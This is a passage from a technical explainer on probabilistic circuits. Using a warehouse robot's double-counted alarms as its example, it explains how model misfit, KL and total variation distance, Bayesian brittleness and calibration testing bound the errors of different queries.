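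Cruder approximations often avoid the problem because they stay close to point estimates. A better prior also helps. When the researchers narrowed the prior in the directions in which the training inputs hardly vary, accuracy on corrupted images improved in most of their tests, though the network was still less accurate than the point estimate on low-contrast images.

Here a more exact calculation gave worse answers than a point estimate from the same model family, so the family was not the cause. But the result is about averaging over parameters. A circuit with fitted parameters is already a point estimate, so the result gives no reason to answer queries about the alarms less exactly.

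Suppose the engineer makes the circuit Bayesian by replacing Q with a full table of the eight states and using a prior worth one imaginary record in each. The sensors never disagree in the log. If a wire later breaks, so that A fires and B stays silent, the exact Bayesian probability of a person is 0.50, whether the log holds ten records or ten million. That probability comes entirely from the two imaginary records in which A fires and B stays silent, one with a person and one without.

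### The dispute over posterior temperature

SafeBayes flattens the posterior, but neural network researchers have often found that sharpening it improves predictions. They raise the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below one, and call the result a cold posterior. If exact Bayesian inference were ideal, neither flattening nor sharpening should help, and researchers still don't agree on why cold posteriors do help.

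In their sampling study, Izmailov and colleagues found little evidence of the effect and attributed it largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of images. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites later work arguing that the effect depends on the network's architecture and that augmentation does not explain it in every model. The effect also appears in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures on simple video games and found a clear link between lower temperatures and better play, even though lower temperatures understate the uncertainty.

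Some of the benefit of a cold posterior may come from correcting the solver's errors. A mean-field approximation, for example, treats the parameters as independent in the posterior. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows for Gaussian models that this approximation can make predictions too spread out, and that a suitable cold temperature brings them back to the exact Bayesian ones. In that case the cold posterior predicts better because it is closer to exact inference.

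With enough data, the temperature may stop mattering. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) vary the power on the likelihood alone. They prove that once the posterior has concentrated, its predictions nearly match those of the single best-fitting member of the family, whatever the power. In a simple example with normally distributed data, they varied the power from 0.01 to 100, and it made little difference over most of that range, even in moderate samples. The proof also covers misspecified families, and they conclude that tempering the likelihood cannot correct the miscalibration that misspecification causes. The robot's circuit fits this pattern. With 10,000 records, a power of 0.6 widens the interval from about ±0.010 to ±0.013 and leaves the answer at 0.90.

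This is consistent with SafeBayes's success, because Grünwald and van Ommen's posterior had not concentrated. McLatchie and colleagues also find that tempering helps in small samples. They say that Bayesian neural networks never meet the theorem's assumptions, so it does not settle the dispute over cold posteriors. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, give conditions under which the posterior still behaves well in large samples when the power depends on the data, but they describe practical advice on choosing the power as an open question.

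For an auditor, a large gain from changing the temperature is a warning sign. It can come from a bad prior, a wrong likelihood or a poor solver. If the posterior is exact, the solver is ruled out as a cause.

### A limit on widening the family

Adding one link between A and B would repair the robot's circuit, but repairs are not always that easy. Leland and Choi's *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, the conference version of the hardness result mentioned earlier, shows that even a loose fit can be hard to achieve. The proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of yes/no variables makes a logical formula true. No one knows an efficient method for solving it, and none exists unless P = NP.

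Take a formula F over variables X₁ to Xₙ, add a switch Y, and build a new formula:

(Y and F) or (not Y and X₁ and … and Xₙ)

Now let P give equal probability to every setting that makes the new formula true.

1. If F has no solution, only one setting works, and in it Y is off. The probability that Y is on is 0.
2. If F has m solutions, m + 1 settings work, and Y is on in m of them. The probability that Y is on is m/(m + 1), which is at least 0.5.
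3. A model within a total variation distance of 0.25 from P gives Y a probability below 0.25 in the first case and above 0.25 in the second.

One marginal query would then show whether F has a solution. If someone could efficiently build such a model for every formula and efficiently answer marginal queries on it, satisfiability would be easy to solve. A known inequality between the two distances extends the result to KL divergence, with a threshold of 1/8.

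Q's total variation distance of 0.18 is below 0.25, so even a fit as loose as the robot's is hard to achieve for some distributions. Leland and Choi also examine which query errors a close fit does limit.

The theorem also covers other kinds of models with efficient marginals, so switching from circuits to one of them does not avoid the problem in general. However, the theorem's hard cases come from logical puzzles, not sensor logs.

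Another of their results may be more useful in practice. Some distributions have a compact decomposable circuit, but any circuit that is also deterministic must be exponentially larger, even to approximate the distribution. An engineer who doesn't need to find the most probable state can drop determinism, choose from a wider family of circuits, and still compute exact marginals.

### Telling the three causes apart

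An engineer can usually separate the three sources of model error with three comparisons, each scored by held-out log-likelihood.

| Main cause | More records from the same period | Larger circuit, same records | Same circuit refitted to newer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Score rises | Little gain, or a loss | Little gain |
| Family too narrow | Score stays flat | Score rises | Little gain |
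| World has changed | Flat on old records | Little gain on new records | Score rises on new records |

For the robot, Q's model family is too narrow, so more data would barely help. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 records raises Q's score by about 0.002, and further data can add at most about 0.0003. A circuit with a link from A to B, trained on the same 10,000 records, scores about 0.325 higher and returns about 0.50 for a double alarm.

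A flat result in the second column is weaker evidence. Sidheekh and Natarajan found that the fit often levels off as circuits grow, so a larger circuit may bring no gain even though the family, or the method of training it, is still inadequate. It helps to try circuits with different structures as well as bigger ones. Jewson describes a related sensitivity analysis, which checks whether small changes to the model change the conclusions. If the auditor has camera records, she should also plot the error on the actual query, because the log-probability score looked fine throughout Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment.

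In the third comparison, restocking moves into the robot's shift, people are in the aisle 30% of the time, and Q's score falls from −0.975 to −1.415. Refitting Q to the new records raises the score to −1.261, so 0.154 of the drop is due to Q being out of date. The rest is because an aisle with more people in it is harder to predict.

Refitting also makes the robot's answer worse. After the change, the true probability of a person given a double alarm is 0.79. The old circuit gives 0.90, and the refitted one gives 0.97 because it starts from the right share of people but still counts the alarm twice. The outdated share had offset part of the double counting. The engineer should add the link between the sensors before refitting, which gives 0.79.

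## What a good fit guarantees for each kind of query

If the overall distance between a refitted circuit and the world is small, every unconditional probability the circuit gives is nearly right, but an answer conditioned on rare evidence can still be almost completely wrong.

### Plain probabilities

Learning picks the circuit with the smallest KL divergence, whereas the auditor wants to know how far off an answer could be. Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

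total variation distance ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

The answer to a marginal query is the probability of an event, and its error can't exceed the total variation distance. Leland and Choi therefore conclude that a small KL divergence limits the error of every marginal.

For the robot's original circuit Q, the KL divergence is 0.325, so Pinsker's inequality allows errors of up to 0.40. The actual distance is 0.18, and the probability of any single combination of sensor readings is off by at most 0.09.

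The inequality does not work in reverse, so a small total variation distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence. A model that gives probability zero to an event that happens 1% of the time can have a total variation distance of just 0.01, but its KL divergence is infinite. The inequality is also uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 2, because it then allows an error of 1, the largest possible.

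Leland and Choi prove a similar limit for the probability of the most likely state that fits some evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuit picks the right state. With both alarms on, the most likely state has probability 0.09 in the world and 0.081 under Q, a difference of only 0.009. But under Q, "person present" is nine times as likely as "nobody there", while in the world they are equally likely.

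Two models can also agree on these top probabilities when the fit is poor. Leland and Choi describe two models that spread their probability over so many states that each state gets very little. The models are identical except that one switch is always on in the first and always off in the second. Their top probabilities are almost equal whatever the evidence, yet the distance between the models is 1, the largest possible.

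### Errors by a factor

A warehouse manager might ask how often someone is in the aisle while both sensors stay silent. The true answer is 0.01, but Q gives 0.001. Q understates the danger tenfold, even though the error of 0.009 is small compared with a distance of 0.18.

Leland and Choi prove that no bound on total variation distance, however small, limits errors of this kind. A small KL divergence does little to limit them either. If a circuit understates the probability of a one-in-10,000 event by a factor of 1,000 and is otherwise perfect, its KL divergence is only 0.0006.

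The guarantee does hold in the opposite direction. If every marginal is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value, the total variation distance is at most ε/2. For example, if a circuit gets every marginal right to within 10%, the distance is at most 0.05.

### Dividing by the probability of the evidence

A conditional answer can be off by more than the total variation distance, as with the robot's error of 0.40. Leland and Choi prove that this can happen however small the distance is. They choose rare evidence and, among the cases where it holds, move a little probability from one outcome to another. An auditor can still bound the error if she knows how rare the evidence is.

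Here y is the outcome in question, e is the evidence, δ is the total variation distance, and q is Q's answer, Q(y | e).

1. Let d₁ be P(y and e) − Q(y and e), and let d₂ be the same difference for "not y, and e".
2. Some algebra gives P(y | e) − Q(y | e) = [(1 − q)d₁ − q·d₂] / P(e).
3. The weights 1 − q and q add up to 1, so the size of the top line is at most that of the larger difference. Each difference is the error in the probability of one event, so neither exceeds δ.

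The result is a usable rule:

error of a conditional answer ≤ δ / P(e)

Swapping P and Q in the argument gives the bound δ / Q(e), so the auditor can divide δ by the larger of P(e) and Q(e). The circuit computes Q(e) exactly.

If the total variation distance is 0.001 and the evidence has probability 0.1, the answer is off by at most 0.01. If the evidence has probability 0.0005, the bound is 2, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Suppose the true answer given that rare evidence is 0.99, Q returns 0.01, and Q matches the true distribution on everything else. The total variation distance is then 0.00049, and Q's held-out log-likelihood is only about 0.002 per record below the best possible.

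A double alarm has probability 0.18 in the world, and the distance for the aisle is also 0.18, so the rule allows an error of 1. The actual error is 0.40. (It is a coincidence that Pinsker's inequality also gave 0.40.)

The auditor can tighten the limit by counting only the differences that matter to her query, which distinguishes three cases:

| Case | P (world) | Q (model) |
|---|---|---|
| Person present, both alarms | 0.09 | 0.081 |
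| Nobody there, both alarms | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Anything else | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Over these three cases the distance is 0.09, and the limit on the error falls to 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.50.

If she has a limit on the KL divergence, she can also use it to limit the error in a conditional query. Because KL divergence averages over all records, it is at least P(e) times the divergence between the two distributions conditioned on the evidence. Applying Pinsker's inequality to those distributions gives a maximum error of √(KL / (2P(e))). To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 after a double alarm, the KL divergence would have to be 0.0009 or less, and Q's is about 360 times that.

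The guarantees for different queries are as follows, including one for averages that follows directly from the definition of total variation distance.

| Query | Guarantee at distance δ | Limit for Q | Actual error of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an event | Off by at most δ | 0.18 | 0.18 at worst |
| Average of a quantity between 0 and m | Off by at most δ × m | 0.18 × m | Depends on the quantity |
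| Probability of the likeliest state | Off by at most δ | 0.18 | 0.081 |
| Ratio of the true probability to Q's | None | None | Tenfold for a missed person |
| Probability given evidence e | Off by at most δ / P(e) | 1 for a double alarm | 0.40 |

### What a held-out score can establish

Each of these limits requires knowing the distance, but the engineer has only a held-out log-likelihood. This score can still give a lower bound, because no model can score higher than P on average over a long log. Q's KL divergence is the gap between its average score and P's, so if another model scores higher than Q, the divergence must be at least the difference between those two models' scores. In the aisle example, the circuit with a link between the sensors scores about 0.325 higher than Q, so Q's divergence is at least about 0.325.

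An auditor can therefore use a rival model to prove that Q is a poor fit, but the lack of a rival doesn't prove that Q is a good fit, since perhaps nobody has built a better model yet.

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, made circuits much larger by using sparse tables of weights in the sums. On images and text, their circuits beat earlier ones but scored below the best neural models in the comparison. The last column of the table converts each gap in score into a minimum KL divergence, in nats.

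| Data | Circuit | Best neural model compared | Circuit's KL divergence is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet32 (small photographs) | 4.62 bits per colour value | 3.72 | About 1,900 per image |
| text8 (characters) | 1.57 bits per character | At most 1.47 | About 18 per 256 characters |
| LM1B (tokens) | Perplexity 190 | At most 40 | About 200 per 128 tokens |

These figures are all far above 2, so Pinsker's inequality guarantees nothing about whole images or passages. The neural models in the table date from 2021 and 2024, and a better one would only raise the minimum. Part of the gap on photographs exists because the circuit modelled patches of 8 × 8 pixels separately, missing any dependence between them.

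For single characters of text8, the minimum averages only 0.07. Even if the neural model were perfect, Pinsker's inequality would allow the circuit's next-character probabilities to be off by about 0.19 on average.

The rival's score has to be its actual log-likelihood or a known lower bound on it. Some generative models have log-likelihoods that can't be computed directly, so researchers have estimated them by placing a small bell curve on each of the model's samples and scoring test data under the resulting mixture. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) shows that these Parzen window estimates can be far off for data with many dimensions. In one test, a model that could produce only a fixed set of cluster centres got the highest score, though its true log-likelihood was minus infinity.

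### When the score stops improving

When the score levels off, an engineer may take this as a sign that the circuit has nearly reached P. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu (2026) tested this on 16 × 16 crops of small photographs by repeatedly doubling the number of hidden states (the cases that the circuit's sums can mix). Going from 16 to 32 states raised the score by 97 per image, but going from 512 to 1,024 raised it by only 13.

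They also split the images into two parts in many different ways and measured the mutual information, which is how many bits one part reveals about the other. The average was 3.62 bits in their largest circuit, which had 2,048 states, while they estimated that the data contained at least 8.37 bits. Each doubling of the number of states had added only 0.23 bits on average, so closing the gap at that rate would take about twenty more doublings.

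The robot's circuit has the same defect on a small scale. One alarm gives 0.68 bits of information about the other in the world, but only 0.09 bits under Q. An auditor who wants to ask about one part of an image given another should compare how much information one part gives about the other in the world and under Q, as well as the overall score.

The circuits had enough capacity, since 2,048 states could carry up to 11 bits between two parts. Training caused part of the problem. Shao and Liu chose a better structure and better starting weights, which raised the score by 8.7 to 11.6 per image without adding states.

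### A model that is 99% noise

Suppose someone mixes a good circuit with random noise, with a weight of 0.01 on the circuit and 0.99 on the noise. The mixture is still a circuit and still answers queries exactly. It gives every record at least a hundredth of the probability the good circuit gave it, so the log-likelihood falls by at most ln 100 (about 4.6) per record.

In the aisle example, mixing P with 99% uniform noise would lower the score by 1.39, more than four times Q's shortfall, so the damage would be easy to notice. It would be harder to notice in Shao and Liu's larger circuits, which score around −2,470 per image crop. The same mixing would lower their score by 4.6, which is less than 0.2% and about as much as Shao and Liu gained by choosing a better structure alone. Yet 99 out of 100 images drawn from the mixture would be noise, and many of its marginals would be badly wrong.

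Some of the mixture's conditional answers would still be excellent. If the evidence is the left half of a recognisable photograph, random noise would almost never produce it, so conditioning puts nearly all the weight back on the good circuit. The mixture could then fill in the right half well, even though it is useless for sampling whole images. An auditor who needs good samples or marginals should check those directly.

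### Six standard deviations from the mean

For a continuous quantity, the fit can be good where most of the data lie and very bad in the tails. An engineer who fits a bell curve to a long log of readings gets the right mean and standard deviation, whatever the true distribution is. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) consider a reading at least six standard deviations from the mean. The bell curve gives this a probability of about 2 in a billion, but another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can give it a probability of 1 in 36, about 14 million times as high.

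The distribution reaches that figure only if it puts 1/72 of its probability at exactly six standard deviations on each side of the mean and the rest at the mean. Owhadi and colleagues call the comparison "almost perversely extreme", because even a moderate amount of data would reveal that the curve was wrong. They worry more about a distribution that looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails.

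Suppose a thermometer's errors usually have a standard deviation of 1 degree, but a glitch in one reading per thousand raises it to 5 degrees. A bell curve fitted to a long log of the errors would have a standard deviation of about 1.01 degrees. The true probability of an error larger than six of these fitted standard deviations is about 1 in 4,500, over 100,000 times the probability under the curve. A log of 1,000 readings would contain no such error about 80% of the time.

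The error in that probability is only about 0.0002, so a limit on total variation distance would hardly constrain it. A circuit with many bell curves as leaves has the same problem, because far enough out its tails are only as fat as those of its widest curve. The problem matters most for the tiny risk estimates in some safety claims.

### Opposite conclusions from nearly identical models

Owhadi and colleagues also prove a more general result about Bayesian learning, which they call brittleness. Their setup has a family of distributions, a prior over it, and a quantity to estimate from data. Each distribution in the family can then shift by a small total variation distance α.

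The theorem's main condition is that, as a region of possible readings shrinks to a point, the probabilities that members of the family assign to it must shrink to zero uniformly across the family. Most models of continuous quantities meet it.

Then, for any α above zero, if the instruments are precise enough, the possible posterior estimates cover the whole range that the prior allowed. This holds for any number of readings, whatever their values. Two people could start from almost identical models, see the same data, and reach opposite conclusions.

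Owhadi and colleagues illustrate this with a single reading of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first model is a family of curves, some with most of their probability near 0 and others near 1. After the reading, its estimate of the mean is 0.5. The second model is the same, except that nearly all the curves, other than those concentrated near 1, have a very narrow gap around 0.5 where their density is a billionth of what it was in the first model. If the instrument is precise enough to place the reading inside the gap, the curves without a gap make that reading far more likely than the others do, and the estimated mean jumps to nearly 1.

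The evidence rule explains why such a small change can do this. A very precise reading has a tiny probability P(e), so δ / P(e) is huge even when δ is small.

Owhadi and colleagues argue that the problem remains even without models that have an extreme gap exactly where the reading fell. They also defend considering such models, even if nobody would choose one, because the worst case in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data. In another example, they estimate the probability that a reading exceeds 0.75, and the highest estimate before any data is 0.5. They then require every distribution to give the observed data nearly the same probability.

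If each distribution must give the data a probability within a factor of 2 of a reference value, the highest posterior estimate is 0.8. With a factor of 10, it is 0.99. If all of them must give the data exactly the same probability, the estimate stays at 0.5, but then nobody can learn anything from the data. When the limit applies to each reading separately, the highest estimate rises with the number of readings. With a factor of 1.1 per reading, it is 0.87 after 10 readings and above 0.999 after 50.

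The theorem doesn't apply when there are finitely many possible outcomes, and Owhadi and colleagues say that Bayesian methods are robust in that case. The evidence rule explains why. In the aisle, any possible evidence has a probability of at least 0.01, so a distance of 0.0001 would keep every conditional answer within 0.01 of the truth. But thirty yes/no variables have over a billion states, and at least one must have a probability below one in a billion. The same guarantee for all possible evidence would then require a distance below about 10⁻¹¹. Owhadi and colleagues warn that brittleness can also affect continuous systems divided into finitely many steps.

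Another option is to measure closeness by KL divergence, which would rule out deep gaps unless they were extremely narrow. According to Owhadi and colleagues, this restores a weaker kind of stability, in which small changes to the model have little effect on the spread of posteriors across many possible data sets. For one particular data set, though, the sensitivity still grows without limit as data accumulate. They add that any numerical approximation would also have to be close in KL divergence, a requirement that exact inference meets automatically.

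These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary modelling errors reverse conclusions. But it does mean that an auditor can't trust a posterior merely because the model is close to the world in total variation distance. Owhadi and colleagues suggest using coarser models, and the same idea can help with a single query. Conditioning on "above 30 degrees" instead of "31.417 degrees" gives up some information, but the evidence is far more probable, so the limit on the error is much tighter.

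### Testing the distance directly

For a small system, the auditor can estimate the distance by counting how often each state occurs. With 10,000 camera-checked records from the aisle, the frequencies of the eight states would give an estimate within about 0.01 of the true distance of 0.18.

For larger systems this soon becomes impossible. Suppose Q consists of thirty fair coin flips, but the world produces only half of the possible sequences, and nobody knows which half. The total variation distance is 0.5. Each record looks normal on its own, and the log contains no sign of a problem until sequences start to repeat. The first repeat would come after about 29,000 records on average, compared with 41,000 if Q were right. With a hundred coin flips, it would take about a million billion records. A test that works for any distribution therefore needs a number of records that grows at least with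 the square root of the number of states.

Comparing two circuits takes much less computation, because a computer can look up the probability of any state in both. Pote and Meel's test Teq, from *Testing Probabilistic Circuits* (2021), draws states from the first circuit and divides each state's probability in the second circuit by its probability in the first. Each state scores 1 minus this ratio, or 0 if the ratio is above 1. The average score estimates the total variation distance between the circuits.

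To compare Q with a circuit that represents P perfectly, the test would draw states from Q. The sensors disagree in 18% of these states, and each of those scores 1 because the other circuit gives it probability zero. The rest score 0 because P gives them more probability than Q does, so the average is about 0.18.

The number of draws the test needs doesn't depend on the number of variables. Pote and Meel set the test to tell distances of at most 0.01 from distances of at least 0.2, with a 1% chance of error. Their formula gives 1,328 draws, though they report using 294. The test was right on all 475 benchmarks: 375 small random circuits that took under ten seconds each, and 100 others that took up to an hour.

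Such a test can check that a compressed circuit still matches the original, but it can't compare a circuit with the world, because nobody can look up P. If an engineer fitted Q's family to each half of a long log, the two resulting circuits would easily pass the test, and both would return about 0.90 for a double alarm.

To compare the circuit with the world, the auditor can count the three cases that her query distinguishes. This takes no more records when the circuit has a hundred variables than when it has three. With 1,000 camera-checked records, each share would typically be off by about 0.01, so a distance of 0.09 would be easy to detect. Rarer evidence takes more records. She would need about 200,000 to see evidence with probability 0.0005 a hundred times.

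## Checking calibration query by query

With camera records, the auditor can test the circuit's answers directly. A model is calibrated on a query if the event happens in about 90% of the cases where the model gives it a probability of 0.90, and likewise for every other probability. She has to check each query separately, because a model can answer one kind of question well and another badly. *One Table, Many Queries* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for generating, completing and predicting tabular data on 56 datasets. Among methods that could both generate and predict, those whose generated records looked most realistic tended to rank lower on all four classification measures, including calibration.

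### The procedure

1. Fix the query, the population and the period. Here the query is how likely a person is, given the readings of both alarms.
2. Collect cases with known outcomes that played no part in training. The choice of cases must not depend on the outcome, so reports that guards file only when they find someone won't do.
3. Run the query on each case and group the cases by the model's answer.
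4. In each group, compare the average answer with how often the event happened.
5. Put an interval around each frequency.

If 1,000 camera-checked records come out exactly as P predicts, the result is:

| Alarms | Cases | Q's answer | Person present | Frequency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 180 | 0.90 | 90 | 0.50 (0.43 to 0.57) |
| Both silent | 820 | 0.0014 | 10 | 0.012 (0.006 to 0.022) |

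Both of Q's answers fall outside their intervals, even the one after silence, which is off by only about 0.01.

Q gives only two different answers here. Most models give many, so people sort them into bins, such as all answers between 0.8 and 0.9. Wide bins can hide errors, while narrow ones may contain too few cases to give a reliable frequency. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends plotting each bin at its average answer, because its midpoint can mislead.

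### Scoring the answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises such a table in one number, the average gap between answer and frequency, weighted by each group's share of cases. For Q it is 0.18 × 0.40 + 0.82 × 0.011, or 0.081.

A proper score is a penalty that is lowest on average when the model gives the true probability. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the answer and the outcome, with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "didn't". If the true probability is p and the model answers q, the expected penalty is

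p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is unavoidable given the evidence, and the second is the penalty added by a wrong answer. Log loss, another proper score, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. The next table compares Q with a model that ignores the alarms and with one that gives the correct probabilities.

| Model | Both fire | Both silent | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
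|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.90 | 0.0014 | 0.081 | 0.084 | 0.284 |
| Always 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.179 |

The model that always answers 0.10 has a perfect ECE but is useless to the robot. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about any classifier that ignores its inputs. Training can also produce such a model by accident. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) describes a collapsed training run whose uninformative predictions had an ECE of about 0.0025, compared with about 0.075 for a successful run.

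Proper scores penalise both miscalibration and a failure to tell cases apart, but different scores can weight the same error differently. Q's wrong answer after silence accounts for 0.3% of its excess Brier score but 12% of its excess log loss, so an auditor who worries about missed people should look at log loss too.

Chance also affects these numbers. With 1,000 cases from the aisle, even the correct model would typically show an ECE of about 0.008. Lane describes estimating this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new datasets from the original cases, with replacement, and measuring how much the score varies. He also warns that with enough data, a significance test will reject any real model, so the size of the gap matters more than whether it is significant. According to *V-ECE* (2026), the usual estimate is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on the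 true calibration error.

### Counting one detector five times

Q's overconfidence gets worse as an installer adds alarms to the same detector. Suppose k alarms are all copies of A, and the circuit treats them as independent given H. Each alarm that fires multiplies the odds of a person by nine, and each silent one divides them by nine.

| Copies (k) | Model, all fire | World, all fire | Model, all silent | World, all silent |
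|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 in 82 | 1 in 82 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 in 730 | 1 in 82 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.50 | 1 in 6,562 | 1 in 82 |
| 5 | 0.99985 | 0.50 | 1 in 531,442 | 1 in 82 |

With five copies, the model is nearly certain after every reading, though it has no more information than one alarm provides.

This circuit is a naive Bayes classifier, a type of model known for poor calibration. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) describes naive Bayes probability estimates as particularly poor and attributes this to unrealistic independence assumptions.

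Logistic regression, like naive Bayes, adds up a weight for each piece of evidence, but it learns all the weights together, so five copies of one alarm would share the weight of a single alarm. *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* (2015) compares the two methods because they can represent the same predictions and only naive Bayes assumes independence.

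Overconfidence is easy to miss because it need not change decisions. If the robot stops whenever the probability of a person exceeds 0.05, it stops at both 0.50 and 0.99985. *Learning optimal Bayesian prior probabilities from data* (2021) cites a 1997 study by Domingos and Pazzani showing that naive Bayes usually classifies well even when its independence assumption is badly wrong. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities are well calibrated.

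A false assumption of independence can also make a model underconfident. If two sensors each gave false alarms 10% of the time but never together, a double alarm would prove that somebody was there, yet Q's answer would still be 0.90.

### Measurements on learned circuits

Larger circuits can learn some of the dependence that naive Bayes ignores. Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts*, using multiple-choice questions in medicine, physics and computer science. They prompted one language model to answer as three experts, then trained circuits to combine the three sets of probabilities. In one version, a small neural network set the circuit's weights according to the question. This version had a lower ECE than every other method, including the individual experts and a fixed weighted average.

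The circuit's accuracy was 64.8%, against 66.5% for the weighted average, but results varied by around three or four points between trials. Since one language model served as all three experts, their mistakes probably overlapped, as with copied alarms, and the circuit seems to have handled this overlap. The test covered only one query, for the correct answer given the experts' probabilities, and used questions like those in training.

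In *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026), Tenali and colleagues cite earlier evidence that circuits which combine several sources are well calibrated, particularly when data are noisy or incomplete. But in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* (2023), Ventola, Braun and colleagues dispute the common assumption that circuits are calibrated in general, because they found circuits overconfident on images unlike their training data. *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2020) also warns that learned circuit probabilities lead to overconfident answers when data are scarce, unreliable or conflicting.

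These results don't support a general verdict on circuits. The auditor needs a measurement for her own circuit and query.

### Errors that an average hides

Suppose alarm B is offline in 95% of the records, so the circuit usually sums it out and answers correctly from A alone. If the auditor pools all the records, the ECE is only 0.004, which is less than chance would typically produce in 1,000 cases. But whenever both alarms are online and fire, the answer is wrong by 0.40. The auditor should group the cases by which sensors supplied evidence as well as by the answer.

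Errors can also cancel within a bin. In the earlier example of day and night shifts, the circuit answered 0.50 after one alarm, which was right on average but too low by day and too high by night. ECE misses this because it averages the cases in each bin before calculating the gap. Lane describes a grouping diagram that can detect such errors by splitting each bin into the two groups whose frequencies differ most. This requires the input data and can only find differences between groups that the recorded variables distinguish, so the auditor may never see the problem if nobody logged the time of day.

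### Queries that nobody can test

In a circuit with thirty yes/no variables, a query about one of them has about 69 trillion possible sets of evidence, because each of the other 29 can be true, false or unobserved. One complete record fits many of these sets, but most of the larger ones will never appear in any log. An auditor who tests 1,000 queries with 95% intervals should expect around 50 to look miscalibrated even if the circuit is perfect, so she should use wider intervals or repeat the failed tests on new cases.

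It makes sense to start with queries that trigger an action, and with evidence from many sensors that agree, where double counting does the most damage.

Very small probabilities need enormous samples. If an event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on p:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 cases without an event, the auditor can say only that the probability is below about one in 1,000. To support a claim that it is below one in a million, she needs about three million cases without an event, or about 4.7 million if one event occurs. All of these cases have to match the evidence in the query.

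The cases also have to be independent. A camera that takes one frame per second collects three million frames in 35 days, but consecutive frames of an empty aisle are nearly identical. Counting them as separate cases would repeat Q's mistake with its alarms.

Refuting a claim can take far less data. The circuit with five copied alarms gives a probability of one in 531,442 that a person is present after silence, while the true figure is one in 82. An auditor who checked 300 independent silent cases would have a 97% chance of finding at least one person.

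### A Bayesian who expects to be right

Most queries can't be tested, so a general guarantee of calibration would be valuable. Philip Dawid proved a theorem in 1982 that gives one, but only under the forecaster's own probability distribution. The theorem concerns a coherent Bayesian forecaster, who starts with a probability distribution over whole sequences of outcomes, updates it by Bayes' rule after each outcome, and states a probability for the next one. Suppose we select an infinite series of these forecasts by a rule that uses only what was known before each outcome, such as "night-time forecasts between 0.85 and 0.95". Dawid showed that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the average forecast in that series matching the frequency of the event in the long run.

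*A Method for Avoiding Bias from Feature Selection*, which cites Dawid, states the related result that Bayesian predictions are calibrated on average if the model describes how the data actually arise and the parameters are drawn from the prior.

The objection is that the forecaster is calibrated with probability 1 only under the distribution that produced its forecasts. If an engineer draws 180 double alarms from Q, about 162 will include a person, so Q passes a test on its own simulated data. In the real double alarms, the camera found a person in only 90. Under Q, a count that low has a probability of less than one in 10³⁹.

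Learning from the outcomes doesn't necessarily help, because a Bayesian restricted to Q's family still settles on 0.90. No fixed forecasting rule can be calibrated in every possible world, either. If the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, every forecast is on the wrong side.

Dawid's theorem makes a failed calibration test more informative, because a coherent forecaster assigns probability 1 to passing in the long run. Persistent miscalibration is therefore evidence against the forecaster's whole model.

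### Correcting the answers

Engineers often respond to a failed test by recalibrating, which means leaving the model unchanged and adjusting its answers with a function fitted to held-out cases. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number, T, and a T above 1 moves every answer for a yes/no query towards 0.50. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the model's answer rises.

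For Q, the best temperature by log loss is about 1.9. It changes the answer after a double alarm from 0.90 to 0.76, which is still too high, and the answer after silence from 0.0014 to 0.031, which is now too high. A single temperature can't fix both answers because it also shrinks Q's starting log-odds, which Q counted only once. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. With a multiplier of 0.5 and a shift of −1.10, it gives exactly the right answers, 0.50 and 0.012. Isotonic regression would also give them, given enough data.

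The best correction method varies. In the *h-calibration* (2025) tests, isotonic regression cut ECE from 0.076 to 0.033, while temperature scaling cut it to 0.018. In *CalArena* (2026), Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues ranked the methods by Brier score across nearly 2,000 experiments. They argue that a correction cannot improve a model's ability to tell cases apart, so any improvement in the score must come from better calibration.

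For classifiers with two outcomes, smooth corrections related to Platt scaling did best overall. Methods that sort answers into bins often lowered ECE but worsened the Brier score. With older kinds of models on tabular data, no method consistently beat leaving the answers uncorrected, but correction clearly helped with image classifiers.

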